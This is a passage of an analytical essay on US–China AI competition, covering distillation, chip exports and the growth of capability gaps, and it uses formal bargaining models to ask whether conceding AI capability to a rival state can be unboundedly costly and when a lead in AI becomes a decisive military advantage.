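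More recent reports are mixed. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched one American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but it still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could grow to up to nine months as Washington restricts chips and copying.

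Much of the argument about copying concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AsiaOne describes this and other cases from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. An answer that took a lot of computing power to produce can be reused in training, which appeals to a developer with few chips. But distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and it still requires computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

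Distillation now happens on a very large scale. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper from the American think tank SCSP. One of them, MiniMax, reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. If that is right, MiniMax was continually copying from new models rather than copying an old one once, so each improvement by Anthropic also helped its competitor.

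Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Analysts cited in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) also say distillation is not the only explanation. The gap between US and Chinese models on Epoch's capabilities index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November. SCSP cautions that such figures cannot separate China's own progress from what it gained through distillation. Catching up may also be generally easier than leading, because the leader has already shown what works.

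The source of B's progress matters if A is considering a pause. Schaeffer and tilmanr (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic chips, talent and data, and those obtained from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They argue that it is more important to ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. If most of B's progress comes from A's new models, B will also slow down once it has learned what it can from the existing ones, but if most of it is domestic, B will keep closing the gap throughout the pause.

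Borrowing also happens in the other direction. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese models whose weights are public. Some of what A gives away may therefore come back to it.

### Transfers that fade and transfers that last

In the growth equation dQ/dt = kQ^ε, copying a model or method raises Q once and leaves k unchanged. More chips raise k for as long as B can use them, and lasting access to A's newest models has a similar effect because it keeps adding to the research B can do.

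If ε is below 1, the growth equation has the solution

Q^(1−ε) = Q₀^(1−ε) + (1 − ε)kt

where Q₀ is the capability at the start and t is the time since then. The first term on the right stays the same, while the second keeps growing, so the starting level matters less and less. If two developers improve at rates k₁ and k₂, the ratio of their capabilities approaches

(k₁/k₂)^(1/(1−ε))

This ratio does not depend on where the developers started. A developer with a 10% higher rate eventually becomes 1.21 times as capable as the other if ε is 0.5, and 2.59 times as capable if ε is 0.9. With an ε of 0.8, roughly what Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest for 2026, the ratio is 1.61.

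Suppose B starts with Q = 1 and k = 1 per year. A can either double B's capability once or permanently raise k by 10%. The table gives B's capability as a multiple of what it would have been without the concession.

| Concession | ε | After 1 year | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability doubled once | 0.5 | 1.63 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Rate 10% higher | 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
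| Capability doubled once | 0.9 | 1.88 | 1.42 | 1 |
| Rate 10% higher | 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 2.59 |
| Capability doubled once | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rate 10% higher | 1 | 1.11 | 2.72 | No limit |

In the first year, doubling B's capability looks like by far the larger concession, but the higher rate overtakes it after seven or eight years in each case. A negotiator who judges both by their immediate effect would underestimate the chips, though the difference may not matter much if the two states will bargain again in two years. The one-off gift fades slowly when ε is close to 1. With an ε of 0.9, the gift still leaves B with 42% more capability after ten years, and if ε rises above 1 before then, the remaining advantage will start to grow.

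With an ε of 0.5, doubling B's capability saves it ten months of work, once. A 10% higher rate saves it more than a month every year. Because of crowding, B would need more than 10% more chips to raise its rate by 10% (21% more if λ in Jones's equation is 0.5).

Real chips also wear out or become obsolete. If a shipment raises B's rate by 10% for five years and then stops being useful, it leaves B six months ahead of where it would have been, much like a one-off gift. Only a continuing supply keeps the rate higher. Selling chips is therefore less dangerous than the last column of the table suggests, as long as A can stop selling them.

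Even a permanent increase in B's rate may not let it overtake A. Suppose A's rate is twice B's and ε is 0.5, so that A eventually becomes four times as capable as B. Raising B's rate by 10% reduces A's eventual lead to 3.3 times. B overtakes A in the long run only if its rate exceeds A's, which could happen if A sold B enough chips and B also had more engineers or electricity.

A one-off gift may be worth even less than the table implies because B can imitate A. If B is seven months behind, a model that A replaced a year ago may be worse in most respects than what B already has, though it would still be valuable if it had some ability that B lacked, as in the cyberattack test. A method that B's engineers would probably have worked out or read about within a few months may also be worth little. A pause by A works like a one-off gift too, since a three-month pause shortens the lag by at most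 three months, and A can then resume at its old rate.

Receiving a model does little for a recipient that has too few chips to run it. scaling01 makes this point about an actual race or war between the United States and China, in which the number and speed of chips would determine how many copies of a model each side could run and how fast. The same analysis mentions a rumour that Mythos has ten trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights would fill the memory of about 70 H200 chips, so B would need about 70,000 of these chips to hold a thousand separate copies.

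The value of each concession therefore depends on what B already has. In Jones's equation, doubling either B's chips or the research each chip can do doubles B's research labour, and doubling both quadruples it. Handing over a model therefore gives B much more research labour if A has already sold B many chips.

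## When a lead in AI becomes a decisive advantage

If A's concessions let B pull ahead in AI, the lead affects their bargaining only as far as B can use it to win a war or reduce its own losses in one. Opinions differ widely on how far B could do so. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a lead would enable Chinese projects to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls this kind of argument "more asserted than demonstrated". In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon doubts that AI will help any state take much territory from a nuclear-armed rival. A strategy that RAND has proposed for the United States lists the question among its five main uncertainties, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*.

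### What makes an advantage decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as having enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also specifies duration, defining it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes in every field of power indefinitely.

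Most large leads fall well short of a decisive advantage. The United States has a far larger economy than North Korea and thousands more nuclear warheads, but Fearon points out that neither has given it any noticeable ability to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Winning one war is not enough either. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh but left it far from world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that even the power to destroy a rival may be insufficient, because domination can also require safety from the rival's attacks.

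Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A state with a decisive advantage is almost certain to get its way but may suffer heavy losses, such as cities destroyed by its rival's few remaining missiles. With an overwhelming advantage, it would suffer almost no losses. Patell and Guest define a decisive advantage more strictly than Delaney does, requiring that the expected harm from retaliation fall below an unacceptable level.

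In Fearon's bargaining model, with the numbers used earlier, holding the whole territory forever is worth 10, so a state that has half of it would gain 5 from a war it was certain to win. If retaliation would do more than 5 in damage, the state does better to keep the peace. It might still take small pieces of land, because its rival would not want a nuclear war over a small loss. But a rival about to lose everything has much less reason not to retaliate.

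### From capability to the odds of winning

Territory affects the power function p(x) fairly directly, since an army can draw recruits from it or defend it. AI capability affects p(x) in two steps. It must first give a state something it can use in war, such as better weapons, access to enemy networks or a larger arms industry. Those gains must then improve the state's odds of winning. If either step has little effect, a lead in AI helps little in war.

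Suppose a state's odds of winning equal the square of the ratio of its usable means to its rival's, one of the smooth curves Fearon considers. The table compares two assumptions about the first stage. Either usable means rise in proportion to AI capability, or each extra 1% of capability adds only 0.2% to usable means because most of what an army needs is not AI. The three capability ratios come from the earlier example of a 5% lead with ε = 2.

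| Leader's capability relative to follower's | Leader's chance of winning if means rise in proportion | Leader's chance of winning if means rise by 0.2% per 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 52.4% | 50.5% |
| 1.9 | 78% | 56% |
| 21 | 99.8% | 77% |

Nobody has measured how strongly AI capability affects usable means. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, a follower with 1/21 of the leader's capability would still win almost a quarter of the time.

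Because both of these curves are smooth, there is always a concession small enough to be better than war. If the odds jump, as they do at the ridge, there may be no such concession. The jump could come from either stage, and its likelihood depends on how a state turns AI into power.

### New weapons and cyber operations

An AI that could do the work of a large defence laboratory might design a new weapon in weeks, but the state would still have to build it. Bauschard writes that AI-driven drones require minerals, components, energy, factories, engineers, supply chains and military units that know how to use them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a view on which military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Since robotics is progressing comparatively slowly, AI may not speed up the manufacture of these weapons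 enough to give anyone a decisive advantage, at least in the short term. If so, a state's odds of winning would rise gradually as it produced more of them.

New weapons have sometimes made old ones worthless. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives the example of iron-hulled steamships, which made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo uses "obsolete" to mean roughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. This is about as close to a jump as conventional weapons come, but it took a decade, and more than one navy could build the new ships.

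Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross ground, where better surveillance and targeting would expose them. In his bargaining model, this defensive advantage corresponds to a slope below 1, where the stronger state's gains level off. He sees more danger in a surprise attack, such as a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an invasion of Taiwan. Better targeting could help such an attack if the attacker had it first.

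Cyber operations need no new factories, so they could be the fastest route from a better model to military power. They could also produce a sudden gain, since a newly found flaw may open a previously closed system. Fearon accepts that a state could greatly strengthen its conventional forces if it could disable a rival's military communications while removing every intruder from its own. He does not know whether this is realistic, and he expects the effect to be short-lived. The attacker would have to follow up with bombing or overthrow the government before the victim restored its systems.

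The victim can also prepare by disconnecting its most important systems from outside networks and keeping spare means of communication. Fearon thinks war might even become slightly less likely if both sides can break into each other's systems, because neither could be confident that its own complex operations would work. A concession could matter more if it closed a specific gap in cyber skills, such as the one between Kimi K3 and the best American models.

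### Disarming a nuclear rival

A nuclear-armed state can deter attack if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to hit back. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale writes that an attacker would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other state's arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Pimpale thinks AI-assisted research could make such an attack practical.

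*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects methods from other writers, including finding and destroying submarines and mobile launchers, and building a missile defence that lets nothing through. Delaney mentions tiny drones that would block missile launchers with small explosions, but thinks dozens of warheads might survive such an attack.

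*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile. Let π be the chance that it completely disarms the rival, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

Suppose the rival has 500 warheads, the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one, and I is small enough to ignore. Suppose also that even one surviving warhead causes the full damage D.

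| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Value the prize must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% | 151 times D |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% | 0.65 times D |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% | 0.05 times D |

Increasing the share of enemy warheads destroyed in a first strike from 90% to 99% would make almost no difference to the attacker, but increasing it from 99% to 99.9% changes the decision completely. Steady technical progress could therefore make a first strike tempting quite suddenly, without any single breakthrough. Missile defence adds to this effect, because destroying 99% of the warheads and intercepting 90% of the rest is as effective as destroying 99.9% in the strike itself.

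The attacker, however, could not know which row of the table it was in. Fearon stresses that a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can test the whole operation beforehand. Many steps could also fail together, since one wrong assumption about how to find submarines could leave every submarine intact. If the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance of such a mistake, π cannot exceed 90%, and the prize must be worth at least 11% of D however good the weapons are. If D is the loss of several major cities, few prizes are worth that much.

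Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani made a similar point in an interview with Rodriguez. They argue that even a 95% effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged. In the example with 500 warheads, 25 would survive.

While the attacker is still preparing, the rival can also build more launchers and decoys, or missiles that change course unpredictably. Fearon adds that a nuclear weapon doesn't have to arrive by missile. A state could smuggle small devices into its opponent's territory or hide them on the seabed. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are all trying to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. In the example, if the rival had 1,000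 warheads instead of 500, the chance that a 99.9% effective strike destroys them all would fall from 61% to 37%.

States may not always have time to take countermeasures. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had obtained a complete force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The temptation to strike first would have been strong. In reality, technology advanced slowly enough for each side to protect its ability to retaliate, but automated military research could put one side years or decades ahead. This is a serious objection to relying on countermeasures, though it assumes the leader could build its new systems before its rival could hide more of its old ones.

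As long as second strikes remain possible, a lead in conventional forces matters less in a serious crisis. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and it usually cares most about its own survival.

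### Outgrowing rivals

Economic growth is the slowest of the proposed routes. Zvi explains in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most work, a state's economic power will depend largely on how much AI it can run, much as it depends on labour today. Even if the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower, as it often does in RAND's model, its odds in a conventional war would improve gradually, with no obvious jump.

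Before 1945, a lead of this size would probably have been decisive eventually, but nuclear weapons may have changed that. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to survive against a determined major power. Fearon argues that it can now deter an invasion without one. He concludes that even enormous growth would not help a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

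Growth could still help indirectly. A state a hundred times as rich as its rival could buy far more sensors, interceptors and shelters, and so might eventually come close to being able to disarm it. But the rival would have years of warning, and submarines and decoys would cost it much less than matching the leader's economy.

### How long a lead has to last

All of these routes take time, and the leader may lose its lead before it can use it. A state's conversion time is how long it needs to turn a new AI capability into something it can use against a rival, and then to use it. A lead shorter than the conversion time gives the state no military advantage.

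Suppose state A can design a new weapon seven months before state B can, which is the average lag of Chinese models since 2023. Suppose also that both states need two years to bring the weapon into service. A will then have it seven months before B does. If A needs a year to win a war with it, B will have the weapon before the war is over. And if B can build an effective defence within 17 months of being able to design the weapon itself, the defence will be ready on the same day as A's first weapons.

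The 17-day lead that eventually became a 21-fold gap in capability would be too short to build a fleet of drones or find every submarine, though it might be long enough for a cyberattack.

Kokotajlo argues that faster progress shortens the lead a state needs to gain a decisive advantage. In his view, a great power that had been 30 years ahead of all others during the industrial era could have taken over the world. If technology advanced 10 times as fast, the equivalent lead would be three years, and at 100 times as fast it would be about four months. Leads of that length are fairly common, and an AI developer might keep one by hiding its discoveries. Kokotajlo therefore thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive advantage, even if progress was gradual and many projects took part.

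In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew an important part of this argument. Suppose a developer has secret discoveries that would take everyone else three years to make. If everyone starts working ten times as fast, the others will catch up in about four months. The developer would still need a three-year lead for a decisive advantage, so its four-month lead is only about a tenth of what it needs.

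The developer could keep its three-year lead if its secret research sped up as much as everyone else's. That happens when two isolated developers follow the same path, but Kokotajlo thinks it unlikely for a developer that gets most of its ideas from public research. He still believes that a company might gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research when the acceleration began. He was discussing Paul Christiano's forecast of a gradual acceleration, and he reports that Christiano considers such a lead plausible for major nations but not for companies. The correction therefore weakens the case for a single company more than the case for a state that controls most of its country's AI research and keeps it secret.

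A second weakness of the comparison with the industrial era is that most of Kokotajlo's examples predate nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state whose technology is 30 years behind may lose every battle at sea and still be able to destroy its enemy's cities.

Armies may also be slow to use what AI makes possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI will be transformative, but expect human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in capabilities does. They mean society in general, and a government that feared defeat would presumably change its army faster than its schools. But it would have good reason to be careful with a nuclear first strike. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* points out that fitting a breakthrough into military doctrine, and testing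 it, takes much longer than making it, particularly when a mistake could bring nuclear retaliation.

If organisations limit how quickly a state can benefit from AI, the state with the best AI may not gain the most from it. Fearon suggests that the most important military benefits could go to whichever state uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient. That depends on solving political and organisational problems, for which he thinks good government may matter more than good AI. Access to a better model would then help B only as far as its ministries and factories could use it.

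Even a state that could use its lead may choose not to. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. The United States did not use its monopoly in those years to conquer the world. Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute this to ethical, political and normative constraints. A rival cannot count on such restraint, so it may still bargain as if the leader would use any advantage it had.

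### Whether the odds would jump

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly everything, would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it met two conditions. It would have to improve military capability extremely rapidly or in a single leap, and undermine nuclear deterrence. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or interfere before the leader had gained much.

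Katzke and Futerman assume that both conditions hold without trying to show it. They aim to persuade people who already believe in a decisive advantage that racing for one would be dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also assumes a jump. In its model, the first state to develop human-level AI it can control dominates its rival completely and faces no second strike. So neither work is much evidence that a jump would occur.

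*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. During a rapid intelligence explosion, those months could be the difference between AI roughly as capable as people and AI that is substantially more capable. Aschenbrenner believes the resulting advantage would overcome even nuclear deterrents.

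Delaney describes how a developer that automates AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, use it to interfere with its rivals' AI projects, and build up first an economic and industrial advantage and then a military one. But Delaney denies that any threshold makes this outcome certain. Reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on how large the gap in capabilities becomes. The gap may never become large enough if progress is slow, but if progress is very fast, the rival may notice too late to respond.

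This account supports a rapid rise in the odds better than it supports a jump. If the odds rise smoothly with capability, A can still make a transfer small enough to tolerate, but it could still face the kind of rapid shift in power that Powell describes.

A more radical argument is that people cannot judge which defences would hold. Rendall and colleagues suggest that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas speculating about how humans could defeat them. They also object to Fearon's doubts about defining superintelligence, because a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. That is fair, but it doesn't help A tell a dangerous concession from a harmless one. Fearon replies to arguments of this kind that if AI could do anything physics allows, racing to build it would make little sense either, because nobody could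 safely trust even their own government with it.

States bargain according to what they believe about the odds, so an imagined jump can also cause a war. Delaney sees about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, while acknowledging that nuclear weapons make this outcome less likely. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders may instead dismiss the idea as science fiction. They also note that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two states can more easily disagree about who is stronger.

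Governments may not have time to correct these beliefs through experience. Miles Brundage, who wrote another chapter of the Perry World House volume, observes that the Cold War became fairly stable only after governments had spent years developing ideas about deterrence and ways to communicate with each other. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that there is no obvious point in a rival's AI progress at which to attack. A government that believes such a point exists but doesn't know where it is could wrongly conclude that even a small transfer would take its rival past it.

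## Whether any concession becomes unboundedly costly

The argument that A should never concede any AI capability to B needs six premises:

1. Whatever A transfers enters B's self-improvement loop.
2. The resulting change in the gap between them keeps growing.
3. This growing difference in capability becomes a growing difference in power.
4. B cannot bind itself not to use that power against A.
5. A has no smaller or more reversible transfer to offer instead.
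6. A is better off refusing than conceding.

If all six are true, no concession is worth making, whatever B offers in return. All six may well be true of a particular transfer, such as handing over the weights of a very capable model shortly before AI research accelerates. But the argument is about every possible transfer, so it holds only if no concession is small enough to be harmless.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine" that accepts the first three premises in a very strong form. It holds that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and its rivals can only grow, at an ever faster pace, until nobody can catch up. The evidence supports the weaker claim that self-improvement widens a gap only while progress is accelerating. Imitation narrows the gap, and factories, armies and nuclear weapons all limit what a lead in capability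 is worth. The doctrine also favours whoever is ahead. If A leads and gaps only grow, a small concession to B makes A's lead smaller than it would have been, but B still falls further behind unless the concession puts it ahead of A.

A transfer can also enter B's loop without having a lasting effect. Burtsev models developers as a network in which each one's progress feeds its own further progress and can also pass to others. In one illustrative set of values, the leading laboratory's loop is just strong enough to sustain itself, while the loops of two other laboratories are too weak. A single transfer to either of those two would give it a boost that fades unless transfers continue or its own loop becomes stronger.

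### What "unbounded" could mean

In Fearon's bargaining model, a state's total loss is limited. With δ = 0.9, holding the whole prize forever is worth ten periods of it, so A cannot lose more than 10, plus its losses from any war. If the two states start with half each, the limit is lower. Suppose A makes a concession that leaves B certain to win any war from the next period on. A still has its half for one period, worth 0.5, and can then give up everything without a fight. A would have had 5 if the original division had lasted forever, so it loses about 4.5 by making the concession. Once B is certain to win, further growth in B's capability takes nothing more from A.

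The loss per unit conceded has no such limit if self-improvement can multiply B's gain indefinitely. Suppose A gives up 0.1% of the total at parity. If this raises B's odds of winning by 0.1 percentage points, A loses 0.01 periods' worth of the prize. If self-improvement multiplies B's gain 62 times before the next bargain, B's odds rise by 6.2 points and A loses 0.56 periods' worth from the same concession. Unbounded loss per unit is the most defensible version of the claim, but A can respond to a high loss per unit by conceding fewer units.

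The total loss can be infinite only if the stakes are infinite, which can happen if the prize keeps growing. With δ = 0.9, growth of more than about 11% per period outpaces the discounting, and if it never ends, the value of the future has no limit. Coefficient Giving's scenario, in which growth in the leading economies rises towards 18% a year, would be fast enough if it lasted forever. If 18% growth lasted for 25 years and then stopped, the value of the whole future would be finite, at about 100 times this year's prize, compared with ten times without growth. Infinite stakes would require growth to outpace discounting forever, and a state to value a thousandfold increase in output a thousand times as much.

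Fearon shows that the largest share a state will concede shrinks towards nothing as the state puts more weight on the future. Anyone who treats the future as infinitely valuable therefore also has to accept the strange conclusion that A should go to war today, however many people would die, rather than let its chance of winning fall by even a hundredth of a percentage point.

The other way to make the expected loss from a concession infinite is to assume that being subjugated by B would be infinitely bad for A. Fearon's proof that states can avoid war applies even when states regard their own elimination as very bad compared with gaining more territory, as long as it is not infinitely bad. With an infinite loss, discounting has no effect, and a tiny chance of subjugation in 100 years is as bad as certain subjugation tomorrow. But then war is infinitely bad too, because A might lose, and so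 is refusing the concession, because B might overtake A by its own efforts. The assumption therefore gives A no reason to prefer refusal to any other option that risks subjugation.

A could instead choose whichever option makes subjugation least likely. This rule is coherent, but it does not always favour refusal. Suppose refusing carries a 20% chance of war, which A would lose half the time, so its chance of subjugation is 10%. If conceding reduces the chance of war to 5% and A's chance of winning to 45%, the chance of subjugation falls below 3%. A should then concede, unless it expects one concession to lead to another until it has nothing left.

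### How small a concession has to be

Fearon's acceptance rule makes it possible to calculate how much less A should concede when self-improvement amplifies B's gain. Suppose A and B have half each, and every unit that A concedes raises B's odds of winning by b units by the next period. The largest slice that A would accept rather than fight is

c(1 − δ)²/(1 − δ + δb)

With δ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, this equals 0.05 / (1 + 9b). A gains 0.05 by delaying war for one period. For each unit it concedes, A loses one unit now and 9b units in the future, because B will bargain with better odds from the next period on.

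Let b be 1 without self-improvement, so that a state with 51% of the total wins 51% of the time. If a small gain for B doubles before the next bargain, it raises B's odds by twice as much, so b is 2. The table uses b = 2 and the larger amplifications from the earlier example of a 5% lead with ε = 2.

The last two columns express the slice in terms of AI. For the head start, the two states are dividing their combined AI capability, which is growing 100% a year at the time of the transfer. For the chips, each state already has five million, A sells B new ones, and B's share of the total is what matters.

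| Amplification | Largest acceptable slice | As a head start for B | As chips sold to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 7 days | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.0026 | 4 days | 53,000 |
| 13 | 0.00042 | 15 hours | 8,500 |
| 62 | 0.00009 | 3 hours | 1,800 |

The slice shrinks to less than a fiftieth of its original size, but no finite amplification reduces it to zero. In every row, A tolerates a fall of about half a percentage point in its chance of winning, but as amplification grows, a smaller concession is enough to cause that fall.

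The last two rows are somewhat too pessimistic because a 5% lead grows more than proportionally near the asymptote. With the same ε over the same time, a very small lead would grow only about 10-fold or 20-fold.

The calculation counts B's gain only up to the next bargain. Later growth cannot make accepting the slice worse for A than the calculation assumes, because A can still go to war at the next bargain with the odds it has then. But A may have to fight at that point if B is still getting stronger fast enough to satisfy Powell's condition for war.

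Fearon's model makes several simplifications that affect how its results apply to AI. Resources only change hands in the model, so B's gain is always A's loss, but a state that gives its rival a copy of an AI model keeps its own copy and continues to improve. The prize also has a fixed size, whereas sharing AI might make both states richer, which would reduce A's loss from a concession. And because B's probability of winning cannot exceed 1, amplification stops mattering once B is certain to win. If the gain grows 62-fold, that happens when B has gained 0.8% of the total.

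The model also lets B make all the demands. If A made the offers, it would tolerate a much larger loss of power, as in the ridge example.

### Whether AI can be conceded in pieces that small

Chips are more than divisible enough for A and B to bargain over. In the example with five million chips on each side, amplification would have to exceed about 110,000 before A would rather fight than sell B a single chip. Even with an ε of 2, AI capability would have to grow about 110,000-fold before the next bargain to reach that level.

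American chip sales to China have come in instalments. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a US official said in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of AI chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. A month later, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's American-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If these chips were like those in the example, one company's full allowance would equal the acceptable slice without amplification, and would be more than 50 times too large with an amplification of 62.

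Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of products from the H200's chip family in the quarter to 25 October, before it stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive did not say why, or whether the halt would be permanent. A seller can therefore stop a concession of this kind partway through. The buyers keep the chips they already have, but those will become obsolete.

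A model is harder to divide, because half of its weights are useless on their own, but A can choose which model to hand over. Developers usually save copies of a model at many points during training, so A could in principle pick one that is only slightly better than B's own. A head start of seven days might just about be achievable this way, but three hours would not be, because nobody can measure capability that precisely. Two sets of tests on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which anyone could examine, put it two months and eight months behind the American frontier.

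Average capability may also be the wrong thing to match. A model that is no better than B's overall could still be far ahead in one skill, such as finding flaws in computer networks. A could try to remove that skill before handing the model over, but B would have the weights and could train the model further to restore it.

Research methods may be the hardest to concede in small amounts. A can share a minor idea instead of a major one, but it can't easily share only a small part of one, and B's engineers might work out the rest from a hint. The value of an idea also depends on what B already knows. A method that saves most developers a week might complete something B has been working on for a year.

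Network access looks much easier to limit, because A can restrict it by the hour, by the number of questions or by the type of task, but B keeps whatever it learned from the answers. The researchers in Shanghai trained a model on only 10,750 examples, which a customer could collect very quickly. A therefore has to judge the concession by how much B can copy, and even a short period of unrestricted access could be a large one.

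So A can offer a small enough concession in chips, and probably in carefully limited access. With strong amplification, there could well be no small enough concession in weights and methods. In that case, A should refuse to hand them over if B would not fight for them, but needs to find another way to satisfy B if it would.

A concession can be something other than AI. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) distinguishes capabilities, which affect a state's odds of winning a war, from benefits, which a state values for their own sake. A could offer B fishing rights or support in another dispute, which would do little for B's AI research. Money is riskier, because B can spend it on chips and engineers.

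### Bargaining over the growth in power

Chadefaux mainly questions the premise that B cannot bind itself, asking why states that fear a shift in power would not simply negotiate over the shift. A rising state may be unable to credibly promise not to use its future strength, but it can give up some of that strength in advance.

Chadefaux first models two states bargaining over a territory for two periods. Suppose δ = 0.9, the declining state's war cost is 0.5, and the rising state has a 40% chance of winning now. If that chance will exceed 90% in the second period, war is unavoidable, even if the rising state offers the whole territory in the first. Chadefaux then lets the states also bargain over the military resources that determine these odds. The rising state can now give up enough resources to keep its later chance of winning at a level the declining state can accept, so war never occurs,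 however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is one of Chadefaux's historical examples. The United States was building a fleet that would soon have overtaken Britain's, and relations between the two countries were deteriorating. The treaty limited the navies of five powers and required the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

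The European Coal and Steel Community, which France, Germany and other countries founded in 1951, may be closer to the AI case. Coal and steel were essential for making weapons, so the founders put both industries under a common authority that could monitor production and impose fines. The authority could not use force against a member that broke the agreement, but its monitoring would give the others early warning. The arrangement also let Germany's economy grow without that growth turning into a sudden military advantage.

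Chips could play a similar role in a bargain between A and B. B can't unlearn a method, but Chadefaux argues that knowledge and other immaterial strengths mostly matter in combination with material ones. In one formula, a state's power is M^α × I^(1−α), where M is its material capabilities and I its immaterial ones. If α is 0.5, a state whose know-how has doubled returns to its old level of power if it gives up half its material strength. B could therefore agree to limit its data centres in return for A's model.

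B might not agree to this, because the same chips would also run its companies and hospitals. Chadefaux mentions that China may be unwilling to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. When one object provides both benefits and power, as territory does in Fearon's model, Chadefaux finds that war can occur even if the odds change smoothly, when they respond steeply enough to resources and the two states differ in patience. The rising state has to make large concessions early and expects to recover them once it is stronger, so it may refuse if it is impatient. Fearon's result that the states can always find a peaceful division assumes that they are equally patient. Self-improvement makes this assumption more important, because amplification has the same effect as steeper odds.

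B may also have other rivals. If it gives up chips to reassure A, it becomes weaker against a third state, C, and Chadefaux shows that this can make war with A the better choice. The problem gets worse with each additional rival, although the model ignores alliances, which could make up for some of the lost strength.

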